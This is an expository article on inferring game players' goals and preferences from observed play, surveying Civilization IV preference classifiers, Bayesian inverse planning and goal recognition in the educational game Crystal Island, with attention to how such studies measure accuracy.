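# Inferring a player's goals from observed play so that a game AI can advise or play in their place

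## What it takes to play on someone's behalf

Player modelling is the part of game AI research that builds descriptions of people from the way they play. Researchers have mostly used these descriptions to make computer opponents stronger or to adjust a game's difficulty. A program could also use them to serve the player directly, by suggesting moves, helping out or taking over while the player is away. To do this, it would have to work out from the player's moves what they want and how they go about it, because a game's log doesn't record goals.

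In a strategy game like *Civilization*, each player builds up a people from its first settlement and competes with rival nations. A player who has to leave at turn 150 might ask the AI to carry on without her. She wants a stand-in, a program that makes her moves as she would want. *Player Modeling in Civilization IV* (Spronck and den Teuling, 2010) lists six ways to win a match of up to 460 turns, some by military conquest and others by scientific or cultural domination. She may therefore be handing over about two thirds of the match, and asking the AI to win doesn't tell it which kind of victory she wants.

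Suppose a player has always disliked war. Winning without war is her meta-goal, a standing aim that she carries from match to match and that decides which goals she adopts. In this match it has led her to pursue a cultural victory, which is her current goal. Founding a third city is a subgoal, a step towards that victory. Her method is how she habitually pursues these aims, including characteristic mistakes such as starting expensive monuments too early and leaving her border towns without walls. Her play can also be divided into domains, which are parts of the game with their own kinds of choice, such as war, research or trade. She may be shrewd in one and careless in another. *Terra Nova* (2025) presents a test environment for AI agents, inspired by *Civilization V*, that covers many domains at once. An agent has to manage units, cities, trade routes and diplomatic relations through hundreds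 of separate controls, with five opponents on the map.

A stand-in can get one of these right and still fail. If it knows her goal but not her meta-goal, it will do well until a rival puts the cultural victory out of reach, and then it has no basis for choosing between a space programme and an invasion. If it knows only the subgoal, it founds the third city and has nothing left to do. It is harder to decide how much of her method to copy, since she presumably wants the stand-in to keep her taste in cities but build the walls she leaves out.

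*Beyond the Rational Player*, by Hinrichs and Forbus, describes an agent for the strategy game *Freeciv* that organises its own play in layers like these, building a hierarchy of goals from what it has learned. A stand-in, however, has to infer someone else's goals, which nobody can observe directly. Zhu and Ontañón (2020), in *Player-Centered AI for Automatic Game Personalization*, borrow a scheme from the cognitive scientist Don Norman in which a vague goal ("find a movie to watch") becomes a more specific intention (find a good one on Netflix) and then a sequence of actions. An outsider sees only the actions. They cite a player who got lost in one area of *Silent Hill: Shattered Memories*, a horror game that adapts to its player. The game treated the wandering as a choice to stay there and added more content of the same kind. A stand-in would make the same mistake if it took every lost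 scout as a sign that the player loves exploring.

### Why the strongest AI is not enough

If a player hands her position to the strongest AI available, it will probably win, but it may do so through a war she did not want. A program that maximises its chance of victory will take the opportunity to attack a neighbour with a weak army. She may return to find that it has won the game and destroyed a city she had traded with for a hundred turns.

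The AI that ships with such a game has a different defect. It may be designed to be a pleasant opponent, which doesn't make it fit to run a player's empire. According to Designer Notes' *Donkeyspace AI Interview*, the AI in single-player *Civilization* rarely punishes a human for expanding fast. Designers deliberately avoided early attacks because they are hard to program and would be a bad experience for players. *The future of game AI*, a thesis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposes artificial players that learn the most effective tactics from games between humans. Such an AI might replace an absent player very well, but it would play like a mix of other people rather than like the person it replaced.

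*Estimation of Player's Preference for Cooperative RPGs Using Multi-Strategy Monte-Carlo Method* (Sato, Ikeda and Wada, 2015) reports measurements that bear on this gap between winning and satisfying the player. It studies computer team-mates in a role-playing game where a party of heroes fights monsters in turns. The heroes usually win, but players differ over whether they want to win with little injury, with magic left over for the next battle, or quickly. The paper calls these aims sub-goals, but they are closer to meta-goals, because none of them is a step towards winning. In the hardest of the five battle settings, both heroes survived 98.8% of 1,000 battles when one simulated hero played to avoid injury. When the same hero put ten times as much weight on magic and speed as on health, the figure fell to 83.6%. Someone who likes quick fights accepts more risk to get them, and a team-mate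 that refuses to take that risk is a nuisance.

Their program learns these tastes from the player's own moves. For each recorded move, it simulates the rest of the battle for every action open to the player, under several styles of play, and averages the health left, the magic left and the turns used. It then tries 961 combinations of weights on those three results. A combination gets a penalty point for each rejected action it ranks above the one the player chose, and the program keeps the combination with the fewest points. The computer team-mate picks the action that scores best under those weights.

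Sato and colleagues first tried this on artificial players whose weights they knew. Very different weights sometimes produced nearly the same play, so the researchers scored the program by how often it chose the same action as the target player. It matched the target in under 60% of situations after half a game and in over 70% after eight games. The program had little room to improve beyond that, because the target relied on random simulations and made the same choice again only 72.4% of the time.

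Ten people with experience of such games were then told what to aim for. They played four battles while the program watched, and rated their team-mates out of five in four more. Players who had to win quickly while saving magic gave the adapted team-mate 4.0 on average, against 3.0 and 2.7 for two team-mates with fixed preferences. Players who only had to be quick gave it 4.2, but gave 4.0 to the fixed team-mate that already favoured speed. Adapting therefore helps a lot only when the fixed preferences don't match the player's goal. The evidence is modest because the sample is small and the players were following instructions, not their own inclinations. Still, four battles were enough to produce a team-mate that people rated higher than the fixed ones under every instruction.

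### Predicting her moves and serving her aims

An action model predicts what a player will do in a situation without modeling her reasons. Spronck and den Teuling explain that developers usually build one by counting actions or matching short patterns of moves. A preference model describes what the player values and predicts her actions from that. Spronck and den Teuling also include skill in the preference model, so it covers both what she wants to accomplish and how far she can accomplish it.

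Some researchers favour preference models for any program meant to do something other than beat the player. An action model covers only situations for which it has stored actions, whereas a preference model can explain a move and extend to new cases, they argue, citing Donkers and Spronck (2006), *Preferenced-based player modeling*. Suppose a neighbour offers an absent player an alliance against a third nation at turn 200, and nobody made her such an offer in the first 150 turns. A count of her past moves can't suggest a response, but a model that records her as averse to war can at least recommend declining. Developers seldom build preference models because they can measure actions but not preferences.

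An action model has the advantage of learning her method without anyone having to describe it, but it also learns her mistakes. It would correctly predict that she leaves her border towns unwalled, and if it played in her place, it would leave them unwalled too. *alignment and deep learning*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this problem with a smoker who wants to quit but struggles to. A program that assumes he does what he wants will infer that he wants both to keep smoking and to complain about it. To infer his goals correctly, it needs a model of what he values and a separate model of how he fails to act on those values.

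How much this matters depends on the program's job. A program that only predicts the player's moves should predict her blunders too. An advisor, which suggests moves and leaves the decision to her, should leave the blunders out, but a wrong guess about her goal does little harm because she can ignore bad advice. An assistant acts in the game beside her to further her goal, so its errors affect the game directly, though she is there to see them. A stand-in plays with nobody watching, so if it misreads her at turn 150, it can go on misreading her for 310 turns.

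The jobs also call for different moves, even when the program has guessed the same goal. Freedman and Zilberstein (2018), in *Roles that Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition with Planning Can Play*, give the example of a companion character in a game. If the player is busy with one part of a puzzle, the companion should probably work on the rest, which means doing what the player is not about to do. If the player retreats, the companion can hold off the enemy behind her or run alongside, depending on whether it would survive. They complain that research has kept recognition separate from deciding how to respond. Plan recognition programs identify an agent's task from its actions, and intent recognition programs identify its goal or next actions, but both typically do so without regard to how the result will be used. They describe some exceptions, including a robot that predicts a person's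 upcoming subtasks, asks whether it may do them instead, and plans its own actions only after getting permission. A game companion could also ask the player for permission, but a stand-in could not because the player has left.

Stand-ins have existed for a while in narrow settings. Smith, Lewis and colleagues (2011), in *An Inclusive Taxonomy of Player Modeling*, discuss the Drivatar, a computer driver in the racing game *Forza Motorsport* that learns one person's driving style. They write that a trained Drivatar "can stand in place of the original human player", so friends can race against someone who is not there. They class it as a generative model, which produces moves in a person's place, as opposed to a descriptive model, which gives a designer something to read. They also note that it cannot predict which cars or upgrades its owner would buy. It covers only driving, while a stand-in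 for the player who left at turn 150 would have to cover every part of the game.

### Working back from moves to goals

Suppose the program has a list of goals she might be pursuing. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the probability of each goal once the program has seen her moves:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × the product of P(action | state, goal) over all actions seen

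The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The program computes the right-hand side for every goal and divides each result by their total, so that the probabilities add up to one. P(goal) is the prior, the probability of the goal before any moves are observed. Each factor in the product is the probability that a player with that goal would have made that move in that state of the game.

Filling in those factors takes a theory of how people choose. The usual one treats the player as Boltzmann-rational, meaning that she chooses better actions more often, though not always:

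P(action | state, goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for that goal)

Here exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The parameter β sets how reliably she picks the better action. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at a very high β she almost always picks the best action. The procedure is called Bayesian inverse planning because it infers a goal from actions, the reverse of planning actions to reach a goal.

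Suppose she now chooses between a temple and a barracks. For a culture goal, a temple is worth 3 and a barracks 1. For conquest, a temple is worth 1 and a barracks 2. With β = 1, a culture player builds the temple with probability e³/(e³ + e¹), or 0.88, and a conqueror does so with probability e¹/(e¹ + e²), or 0.27. If the two goals start out equally likely and she builds a temple, the probability that her goal is culture rises from 50% to 0.88/(0.88 + 0.27), or 77%. Building a second temple squares both likelihoods in this formula, which raises the probability to 91%.

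With β at 0.2, which describes a player who chooses much less reliably, the two probabilities are 0.60 and 0.45. After one temple, the probability that the player's goal is culture is just 57%. Only the assumed skill has changed, but it would now take eight temples in a row to reach 91%.

| Moves seen | Probability of culture, β = 1 | Probability of culture, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| One temple | 77% | 57% |
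| Two temples | 91% | 64% |
| One barracks | 14% | 42% |
| One temple and one barracks | 35% | 49% |

A barracks and a temple do not cancel out as evidence, because at β = 1 a conqueror is about six times as likely as a culture player to build the barracks, while a culture player is only about three times as likely as a conqueror to build the temple. Overestimating the player's skill gives each building too much weight. At β = 3 a single barracks lowers the probability of culture to 0.3%, so if a novice clicks on the wrong building, an AI playing in their place might build an army they don't want.

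The program can include her meta-goal in its prior. If she went for culture in nine of her last ten matches, it can start with a 90% probability that she is going for culture again, instead of 50%. At β = 1, seeing one barracks then lowers that probability to 59%.

All of this assumes that the player has a single goal throughout. *Learning Rhetorical Structure Theory-based descriptions of observed behaviour* (2022) reports that, in earlier work on inverse planning, a model in which the goal may change did better in some test configurations and a model with subgoals did better in others. A player's standing aims may also change. Zhu and Ontañón describe a project based on a theory that treated play style as a fixed trait, but the project's 58 participants regularly changed style from one quest to the next.

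A game's own rewards can also make play poor evidence of a player's goals. In the first version of *Avian*, an educational game about bird watching that Zhu and Ontañón worked on, most players seemed to share one play style. The actions that marked that style were the way to win, and most of the game's content involved them. After the designers added rewards for other styles, players were spread more evenly across the styles. In the temple example, if a temple is better than a barracks by the same margin for both goals, building a temple doesn't change the odds between those goals.

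The program also needs a value for β, and there is a proof that observed play does not determine what a player wants without some assumption about how she chooses. It needs the values of each move for each goal too, the 3s, 2s and 1s. These can be written down by hand in a toy example, but in a real match the value of a temple for a cultural victory depends on hundreds of later turns, and computing it for every goal means planning out the rest of the game several times at each move. Spronck and den Teuling avoided this planning by training a program on matches between players whose preferences they already knew, and the program then identified some of the preferences of an experienced human player.

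## Inferring what a player values in Civilization IV

In *Civilization IV*, researchers can check a model of a player's preferences against known values, because the developers wrote the preferences of each computer-controlled leader into the game as numbers. A researcher can let leaders such as Alexander the Great and Hatshepsut play, train a program to infer the numbers from their play, and compare its output with the game's files. Researchers usually can't check a model of a human player this way, because nobody knows the player's true preferences.

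Spronck and den Teuling tried to infer seven of these numbers. One is aggression, on a scale from 1 to 5, which they interpret as a tendency to expand and declare war. The developers call the other six "flavors": culture, gold, growth, military, religion and science. Each leader has either one flavor at 10, or one at 5 and another at 2, with the rest at zero. These numbers resemble meta-goals, since they stay the same for a leader from match to match. But they are cruder, because a high culture value means only that a leader tends to invest in culture, whether for a cultural victory or for something else.

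| Leader | Aggression | Preference at 5 | Preference at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander | 5 | Military | Growth |
| Hatshepsut | 3 | Culture | Religion |
| Louis XIV | 3 | Culture | Military |
| Mansa Musa | 1 | Gold | Religion |
| Napoleon | 4 | Military | Gold |
| Tokugawa | 4 | Science | Military |

Each pair of these six leaders played eight automatic duels on a tiny map. After every turn, the researchers recorded the position from one leader's side as 25 basic features, including the number of cities, wealth, culture and military power. They used only information that a human could see in a match against another human. They added over 100 composite features, which compare a leader with the opponent or with its own earlier position. They dropped the first 100 turns of each match, because all the leaders play them in much the same way, and kept almost 55,000 observations.

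That is less evidence than it sounds, because turns from the same match resemble each other and there were only 120 duels. Worse, there were only six leaders. Tokugawa is the only one who values science and Alexander the only one who values growth, so a program that has only learned to recognize Tokugawa will seem to recognize an interest in science.

For each preference, the researchers trained a classifier, a program that sorts observations into categories, here the preference's possible values. They used support vector machines, which look for the boundary that best separates the categories. To be useful, a classifier had to beat the majority baseline, the accuracy of always guessing the most common value. In new matches between the same leaders, the culture preference is zero in 11,828 of 17,939 observations, so always guessing zero is right 65.9% of the time.

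On these matches, the classifiers clearly beat the baseline for five preferences and barely beat it for growth and science. On matches between six leaders absent from the training data, they fell below the baseline for all seven preferences. *Uma metodologia para modelagem de jogadores baseada em aprendizado de máquina* (Machado, 2013), a master's thesis that reuses the same data, lists the accuracies for every preference except aggression, along with the counts used to calculate the baselines.

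| Preference | Same leaders: classifier | Same leaders: baseline | New leaders: classifier | New leaders: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 78.9% | 65.9% | 88.2% | 100% |
| Gold | 74.6% | 66.5% | 38.6% | 69.9% |
| Growth | 83.5% | 82.3% | 30.8% | 69.5% |
| Military | 61.0% | 35.3% | 34.6% | 66.6% |
| Religion | 79.0% | 64.7% | 59.0% | 83.2% |
| Science | 88.4% | 85.3% | 71.0% | 83.0% |

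Culture is an unfair test on the new leaders because none of them values it. The baseline is therefore 100%, and a single mistake puts the classifier below it. This does not explain the classifier's poor results in the other rows.

Spronck and den Teuling also tested the classifiers on two people. For a novice who played two matches, the classifiers fell below the baseline on every preference. For a veteran who played four, they reached 92% on culture, against a baseline of 51%, and 81% on gold, against 56%. They roughly matched the baseline on growth, military and religion. The veteran's results are surprising because the model had failed on six computer leaders. This may be partly because the researchers had asked the veteran to keep to one focus for the whole match, as a computer leader would. Four matches by one person are also very little evidence.

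For human preferences with more than two possible values, 60–80% of the classifiers' errors landed on a neighbouring value. This is only limited evidence that the classifiers tended to miss narrowly, because random errors on a scale of 0, 2 and 5 would land on a neighbour about two thirds of the time if the three values were equally common.

### Leaders who play alike but value different things

To find out why the model failed on new leaders, Spronck and den Teuling trained another classifier to name the leader behind each observation. It recognised Alexander and Mansa Musa well. Because it had learned to recognise styles of play, it often confused Hatshepsut with Louis XIV, both of whom are mildly aggressive and cultural, and often mistook Napoleon for Alexander, both of whom are very aggressive and military.

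The classifier labelled Washington, one of the new leaders, as Mansa Musa. Both play peacefully and concentrate on their economies, but they share no preferences. Washington has military at 5 and growth at 2, while Mansa Musa has gold at 5 and religion at 2. The classifier also found Cyrus, Peter and Saladin similar to Napoleon. The paper calls these the three aggressive leaders of the new set, although its table gives Montezuma the highest aggression.

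A leader's preference values may not match the leader's play because special-purpose code determines most of a leader's style. Tokugawa, for example, is an isolationist who refuses to make deals with other nations, which slows his research. According to Spronck and den Teuling, he needs his high science value of 5 to avoid falling far behind, so his play doesn't look especially scientific. They conclude that in a game this complex, a model should describe play styles rather than exact preference values.

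A stand-in can do a good deal with only a player's style. If a program classifies the player who leaves at turn 150 as a peaceful builder, the stand-in can keep building peacefully. But that classification doesn't show whether she dislikes war or was waiting for a better army.

Some preferences are easy to see in game data. Machado fitted curves to the culture points of Hatshepsut and Alexander, which give her about 32,000 points on turn 300 and him about 20,000. But he could not distinguish Mansa Musa, who values gold, from Louis XIV, who doesn't, by the gold they collected. In the matches they won, Louis's gold even grew faster. Machado attributes this to Louis's culture, which expands his borders and so brings in more resources. A program that inferred preferences from the size of the treasury would wrongly conclude that Louis values gold.

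It is therefore worth checking that a number changes behaviour before using it as the right answer in a test. Lu, Yuan and Wang (2026) did this in *Beyond Asking*, a study of simulated players in a shooting game. They set each trait to six levels and ran the game five times at each. They accepted the trait only if play changed steadily with it, measures of the other traits stayed the same, and the change exceeded the random variation between runs. They also had to measure play in a way that they had not used to define the trait. The equivalent in *Civilization IV* would be to lower only Hatshepsut's culture value and see what changes. The preferences are in editable files, but Machado considered such an experiment too complicated in *Civilization IV* and refers to one he did in *Counter-Strike*.

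### How a classifier can look accurate by always giving one answer

Machado simplified the task by predicting only whether a leader had a preference, so values of 2 and 5 both became "yes". He left out aggression and compared support vector machines with three other kinds of classifier. Naive Bayes treats each feature as separate evidence, AdaBoost combines the votes of many weak classifiers, and JRip produces if-then rules that a game designer can read. One JRip rule classifies a leader as having no military preference if the leader has never declared war and meets other conditions.

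As a result of the simplification, the two training leaders who value religion, out of six, are exactly the two with no military preference. The classifiers therefore learned "values religion" and "does not value the military" from identical examples. If their answers on military and religion are always opposite, at least one must be wrong for a human who values both or neither. Consistent with this, the accuracies of naive Bayes on military and religion are either the same or add up to 100% for each human player.

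On new matches between the training leaders, three of the four classifiers scored 100% on military and religion. They were helped by two features that describe how the match ended, which a program doesn't have during a match. JRip was the only classifier that never fell below the baseline, and it beat the baseline by at most three percentage points on the other four preferences.

Machado removed the two features before testing three of the classifiers on the new leaders. None beat the baseline on any preference. AdaBoost matched it on military, religion and science because it always gave the most common answer. He reports its 66.6% on military as a 92.5% improvement over Spronck and den Teuling's 34.6%, but always answering "yes" would also score 66.6%. Their classifier also had to choose between three values, which is a harder task.

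Seven people then each played a match for him. His thesis puts the results beside the majority baseline:

| Preference | Majority baseline | JRip | AdaBoost | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 98.4% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 89.7% |
| Culture | 94.5% | 94.5% | 91.5% | 12.8% |
| Gold | 80.3% | 74.5% | 74.5% | 35.9% |
| Military | 78.7% | 25.7% | 21.3% | 61.7% |
| Growth | 64.6% | 36.3% | 35.5% | 62.7% |
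| Religion | 53.5% | 54.5% | 60.7% | 25.3% |

JRip's accuracy was 94.5% for culture and 1.6% for science, and it could have got both figures by always answering "no". Of the 1,825 turns, only 100 came from players who said they valued culture, and 1,796 from players who said they valued science. Both accuracies therefore depend on how common each preference happened to be among the seven players.

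The thesis reports accuracies above 60% for most preferences, which is true if one picks the best classifier for each preference after seeing the answers. A game could not do that. Even then, religion is the only preference for which any classifier beats the baseline, with 60.7% for AdaBoost and 54.5% for JRip against 53.5%. AdaBoost's result is doubtful because Machado writes that it learned to put every observation in one class, and a classifier that does so can at best equal the majority baseline. Either AdaBoost gave different answers for different players, or the baseline was miscounted, in which case the real baseline is 60.7% and no classifier beat it.

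One way to avoid this trap is to compute accuracy separately for the "yes" turns and the "no" turns, then average the two. A program that always gives the same answer then scores 50%, however common that answer is. On science, naive Bayes was right on about 91% of the turns from the six players who reported the preference, but wrong on every turn from the one who didn't. Its average is therefore 46%, compared with an overall accuracy of 89.7%.

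The baseline is a slightly unfair comparison for the classifiers because it uses the human players' own answers. A program that guessed from its training data would have answered "no" on science, since only one leader in six values it. Naive Bayes at least detected that people in general play more like Tokugawa in this respect, but it could not tell one person from another, which a program playing in someone's place needs to do.

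### Asking players what they value

The game has no file listing a human player's preferences. Spronck and den Teuling asked their two players to comment on their matches, then converted the comments into numbers on the leaders' scale. Machado's players filled in a questionnaire after the match, ticking the preferences they thought they had shown and rating their confidence from 0 to 5.

Both methods test the classifier against what the players believe about themselves. Machado points out that a player may find it hard to separate the preferences she would like to have from those she shows in the game. She may also not mean the same thing by "military" as the designers did. If a player reports a military preference but spends 300 turns building theatres, a classifier that answers "no" may be right, but its answer is counted as an error.

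To see whether poor labels had caused the poor results, Machado separated three experienced and confident players from four beginners. He found no consistent difference, although Den Teuling had suggested that experienced players are easier to classify. JRip did better with the experienced players on gold, growth and religion and worse on the other three preferences. With groups this small, one person can change the result. Machado defends his sample by citing a rule that three to five users are enough for a usability test. But that rule is for finding faults in a product, and measuring a classifier's accuracy takes many more people.

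Lu and colleagues add that checking behaviour against self-reports is circular when the purpose of watching behaviour was to avoid relying on them. In their small test with 12 people, game levels built from a player's behaviour scored higher than levels built from a questionnaire. This suggests judging a preference model by what happens when a program acts on it, as Sato and colleagues did when they had players rate their team-mates.

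Players also change their goals during a match. Spronck and den Teuling asked their players to record any change of focus and the turn on which it happened, but asked the veteran to keep the same focus throughout. Their best result for a human player therefore comes from the easiest case, a player whose goals stay the same. Machado's questionnaire has one set of ticks for the whole match, so if a player fights for the first half and then turns to culture, half of her turns are mislabelled whatever she ticks.

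His classifiers also classify each turn separately, and they sometimes assigned one player different preferences on different turns. He suggests treating the turns as a stream instead, so that the estimates become more certain as evidence accumulates. Bayes' rule does this, but successive turns should not be counted as independent evidence. A library that stands for 200 turns reflects one decision, and counting it 200 times would make the estimates far too certain.

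Spronck and den Teuling dropped the first 100 turns because the leaders hardly differ in them, and Machado did the same so that he could compare results. His curves show that Alexander and Hatshepsut found most of their cities in the first 220 turns, at about 0.03 per turn, and expand at less than a tenth of that rate afterwards. So he blames the missing turns for the poor results on growth, where no classifier got above 35.1% on the new leaders, against a baseline of 69.5%. He didn't test this. Four of the new leaders value growth but only Alexander does in the training data, so the classifiers may instead have failed because they had just learned to recognise him.

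Leaving out the first 100 turns matters more for an AI that takes over a player's game than for either study. If the player leaves at turn 150, classifiers like these have only 50 turns of data, which exclude early choices such as where she settled and whom she befriended.

### Language models and the same problem

Language models can read a written account of a match, which removes the need to train a classifier for each game. *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven of them on computer-controlled nations in *Freeciv*, an open-source game modelled on *Civilization*. Each model receives three reports on the state of the world, usually 40 turns apart, with a summary of events and each nation's current course of action. It must then rank the nations by aggression, expansion, trade and building, for which the game engine records the true values.

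As in the *Civilization IV* studies, several traits in *Freeciv*'s standard AI had little or no effect on play. The researchers changed the game's code to make these traits affect play before using them as the correct answers.

The score measures how well a model judges which of two nations is more aggressive. Guessing scores zero, and the estimated ceiling is 0.66. GPT-5.6 Sol did best with 0.23, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 0.17, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 did no better than chance. The scoring formula exaggerates these differences. If guessing gets half the pairs right, a score of 0.23 corresponds to about 56% of pairs, and the ceiling to only 66%. The low ceiling suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the evidence, because nations with different traits often act alike.

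GLM-5.3 was the best of the eleven at forecasting quantities such as a nation's economy and military strength. Like an action model, it could predict how a nation would develop but could not identify what its leader valued.

Li and colleagues also had four of the models advise another model that was playing the game. Compared with having the playing model review its own plans, advice from Sol and Opus raised the plans' game score by 1.40 and 1.28 points, while advice from Kimi K3 lowered it by 0.66 points. Sol and Opus were also better judges of traits and rules, but four advisors are too few to show that this is why their advice helped. Game score also measures success, which may not be what a particular player wants.

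Lu and colleagues compared language models with older methods in their shooting game. The language models beat hand-written rules on most traits, but statistical models trained on measured features of play were stronger overall, so the approach of the *Civilization IV* studies is not obsolete. That approach could be improved by using the kind of record Lu and colleagues used, which lists the options the player had at each decision as well as the one she took. When they removed the list of options, the models got worse at inferring traits that depend on having an opportunity. The *Civilization IV* features describe the state of a nation but not what it could have done, so a model trained on them may be unable to tell whether a player who never attacked prefers peace or never had a neighbour within reach.

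### Turning preferences into decisions

A program that knew what its player values would still have to decide what to build, and her aims compete. In *Freeciv*, domains such as research, expansion and war all draw on the productivity of the same cities. *SAGA* (2026), a study of language-model agents in *Freeciv*, treats this as the core difficulty of such games, because investing in one domain leaves less for the others.

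The *Freeciv* agent of Hinrichs and Forbus derives its hierarchy of goals from a model of what influences what in the game. To increase a nation's population, for instance, the agent can found more cities or make its cities grow faster, and faster growth requires surplus food or a granary. Each of these becomes a subgoal, and one subgoal can serve several goals. The first version recorded which goals conflict but did not use that information to balance them.

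Hinrichs and Forbus (2015), in *Qualitative Models for Strategic Planning*, added a way to balance competing goals. They sort conflicts by how the agent can resolve them. Some conflicts affect the whole nation, such as how to divide revenue among taxes, science and luxuries, whose shares must add up to 100%. Others can be resolved city by city, with some cities building granaries while others build libraries. Priorities can also change suddenly or gradually. For example, saving money may become more important as the treasury empties, until it overrides every goal that costs gold.

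Every goal starts with a priority of 100%, and conflicting goals split that priority between them. A subgoal's share is then multiplied by the highest priority among the goals it serves. Hinrichs and Forbus supply the main goals themselves, and no part of their agent is based on a player's preferences. But a program could replace the starting split with weights inferred from how a person plays.

Suppose a program finds that a *Civilization IV* player resembles Hatshepsut, with weights of 5 for culture and 2 for religion. If it divides priority in that ratio, culture gets 71% and religion 29%. If culture has two conflicting subgoals, such as building theatres and founding a new city, each gets half of culture's share, or about 36%, which is still more than religion gets. For a setting that the whole nation must share, the program can use the weights as proportions. Where cities can differ,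 it can assign about five in seven to culture and the rest to religion.

The same arithmetic shows roughly how a classification mistake would affect play. The classifier that named leaders often confused Hatshepsut with Louis XIV, who has culture at 5 and military at 2. A stand-in that mistook a Hatshepsut player for Louis XIV would correctly favor culture, the player's main interest, but would also give 29% of its priority to the military when the player may dislike war.

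The program would also need weights that measure how much a player values each goal. If a yes-or-no classifier like Machado's is 80% confident that a player values science, the program shouldn't give science 80% of the priority on that basis, because the classifier could be just as confident about a player who values science a little as about one who values it a great deal.

The weights also need to be able to change from turn to turn, because even a player who doesn't care about the military wants walls when an enemy arrives. Hinrichs and Forbus handle this with strategies, which are rules that change priorities based on the state of the game. One strategy gives full priority to founding cities and none to enlarging them while a nation has fewer than ten cities. Another gives gold production no priority unless the treasury falls below ten gold.

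Hinrichs and Forbus compared the agent with and without three such strategies over 100 turns on ten maps. With the strategies, population and scientific output were significantly higher at turn 100, but gold production was significantly lower. They consider this a good tradeoff because an early lead in technology helps later in the game. A player with Mansa Musa's preferences might disagree, and an AI playing in her place could keep the same network but raise the treasury level below which gold takes priority.

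## Recognising a player's current goal in Crystal Island

A player who values culture might currently be founding a city, fighting off a raid or just looking around, and an assistant needs to know which. Researchers at North Carolina State University have studied this problem for years with *Crystal Island*, a game that teaches microbiology to eighth-grade students.

The player arrives at a remote research camp to visit her sick father and finds that an illness is spreading through the team. She has to identify the disease and its source. She can walk around the camp, question characters, read books and posters, and test food in a laboratory. After talking to the camp nurse, she might interview a patient, visit the cook or read about bacteria, in any order. Fewer than half of the students solve the mystery within an hour.

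*Goal Recognition with Markov Logic Networks for Player-Adaptive Games* (Ha, Rowe and colleagues, 2011) lists seven goals. Five are conversations, with the nurse, the cook, a patient, a virus expert and a bacteria expert. The other two are testing the contaminated food and submitting a diagnosis. Strictly speaking, these are subgoals of solving the mystery.

The game's log records when a player completes one of these goals, but not when she began to pursue it. The researchers therefore labelled every action with the goal that the player completed next. They deleted the action that completed each goal, because it would have revealed the goal, and everything after each player's last completed goal. This left 77,182 actions by 137 students, who completed 893 goals, averaging 86 actions per goal.

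These labels record what happened next, which may not be what the player intended. If she sets out for the laboratory, runs into the cook and talks to him, every step towards the laboratory is labelled as pursuing the conversation. Ha and colleagues acknowledge that players often explore without a specific goal and may achieve one by accident. This is acceptable if the game only has to prepare the next scene, but it is a problem for an AI playing in the player's place, because she may want it to resume the interrupted trip to the laboratory.

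### Weighted rules learned from play

Ha and colleagues built a Markov logic network, which is a set of weighted logical rules. Unlike ordinary logical rules, these allow exceptions but make them less probable, and a larger weight lowers the probability further.

For each action, the program is given its type, where it took place and how far the player has got in the story. It uses thirteen rules to infer her goal from these facts. One rule links each type of action to each goal, with a separate weight for every pair. Another combines the action with the player's progress, because picking up food may point to a different goal once she has found the contaminated item. A third combines the current action with the previous one. Another rule, which has no exceptions, is that the player has exactly one goal at any time.

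The network assigns a probability to every complete description x of what is going on, including the hidden goal:

P(x) = (1/Z) × exp(Σ wᵢ nᵢ(x))

Here wᵢ is the weight of rule i, nᵢ(x) is the number of times the rule holds in that description, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. When the goal is the only unknown, the program in effect adds up the weights of the rules that favour each goal and compares the totals.

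Suppose a player picks up some food in the dining hall. With invented weights, the rules about picking things up and about the dining hall might add 1.3 for testing food, 1.1 for talking to the cook and nothing for the other five goals. Testing food then has a probability of e^1.3/(e^1.3 + e^1.1 + 5), or 31%, and talking to the cook 26%. If another rule adds 0.7 for testing food because the player hasn't yet found the contaminated item, the probabilities become 48% and 20%.

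The formula resembles the one for a Boltzmann-rational player in Bayesian inverse planning, but its weights come from what earlier players did rather than from calculating the best move. This suits a game whose players are new to it and spend much of their time wandering.

The network picked the right goal for 48.4% of actions when the researchers repeatedly trained it on nine tenths of the data and tested it on the rest. The majority baseline, which always guesses the most common goal, reached 26.6%. A simpler model, which treated each combination of action, location and story progress as a single symbol, reached 39.6%, but fell to 33.0% when it also considered the previous action. One likely reason is that there are 11,856 possible combinations, so most pairs of them rarely occur in the data.

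### Neural networks and how early they settle

*Deep Learning-Based Goal Recognition in Open-Ended Digital Games* (Min, Ha and colleagues, 2014) replaced those hand-written rules with a neural network. The researchers first trained each layer to restore its input after blanking out half of it, then trained the whole network to predict the labelled goals. On the same 137 students, accuracy rose from 48.4% to 62.3%.

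Much of that gain probably came from using more of the player's history. Averaged over the different versions of the network, accuracy was 48.7% when the network was given only the current action, about the same as the Markov logic network's. It was 60.4% when the network was given the last five actions and the four most recently completed goals.

The same group then used long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) in *Player Goal Recognition in Open-World Digital Games with Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (Min, Mott and colleagues). An LSTM reads actions in order and updates an internal memory after each one. It learns during training what to keep and what to discard. *A Generalized Multidimensional Evaluation Framework for Player Goal Recognition* (Min, Baikadi and colleagues, 2016) compared the LSTM with the earlier network and with a Markov logic network that had improved rules. The paper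 also tested all three on *Uncharted Discovery*, a *Crystal Island* game for younger children, with data from 828 students and a list of 12 goals.

They measured each program's accuracy and how early it settled on the right goal. For each completed goal, they took the sequence of actions leading up to it and found the point after which every guess was correct. The usual version of this measure leaves out sequences in which the last guess is wrong, which can make an inaccurate program look quick.

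In an example with two sequences of three actions each, one program is right from the first action in one sequence and always wrong in the other. It scores 1/3, because only the first sequence counts. A second program does equally well on the first sequence and is right from the second action in the other. It scores 1/2, which makes it look slower although it is clearly better. Min and colleagues therefore added a version of the score that treats a failed sequence as if the program had become right one action after the end. The first program then scores 0.83 and the second still scores 0.5.

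| Game and measure | Markov logic | Earlier neural network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Crystal Island* (7 goals, baseline 26.6%): accuracy | 55.2% | 62.4% | 66.4% |
| Sequences with the right goal at the end | 49.1% | 70.1% | 71.3% |
| Settling point, successful sequences only | 30.8% | 41.3% | 33.3% |
| Settling point, all sequences | 67.7% | 62.7% | 53.2% |
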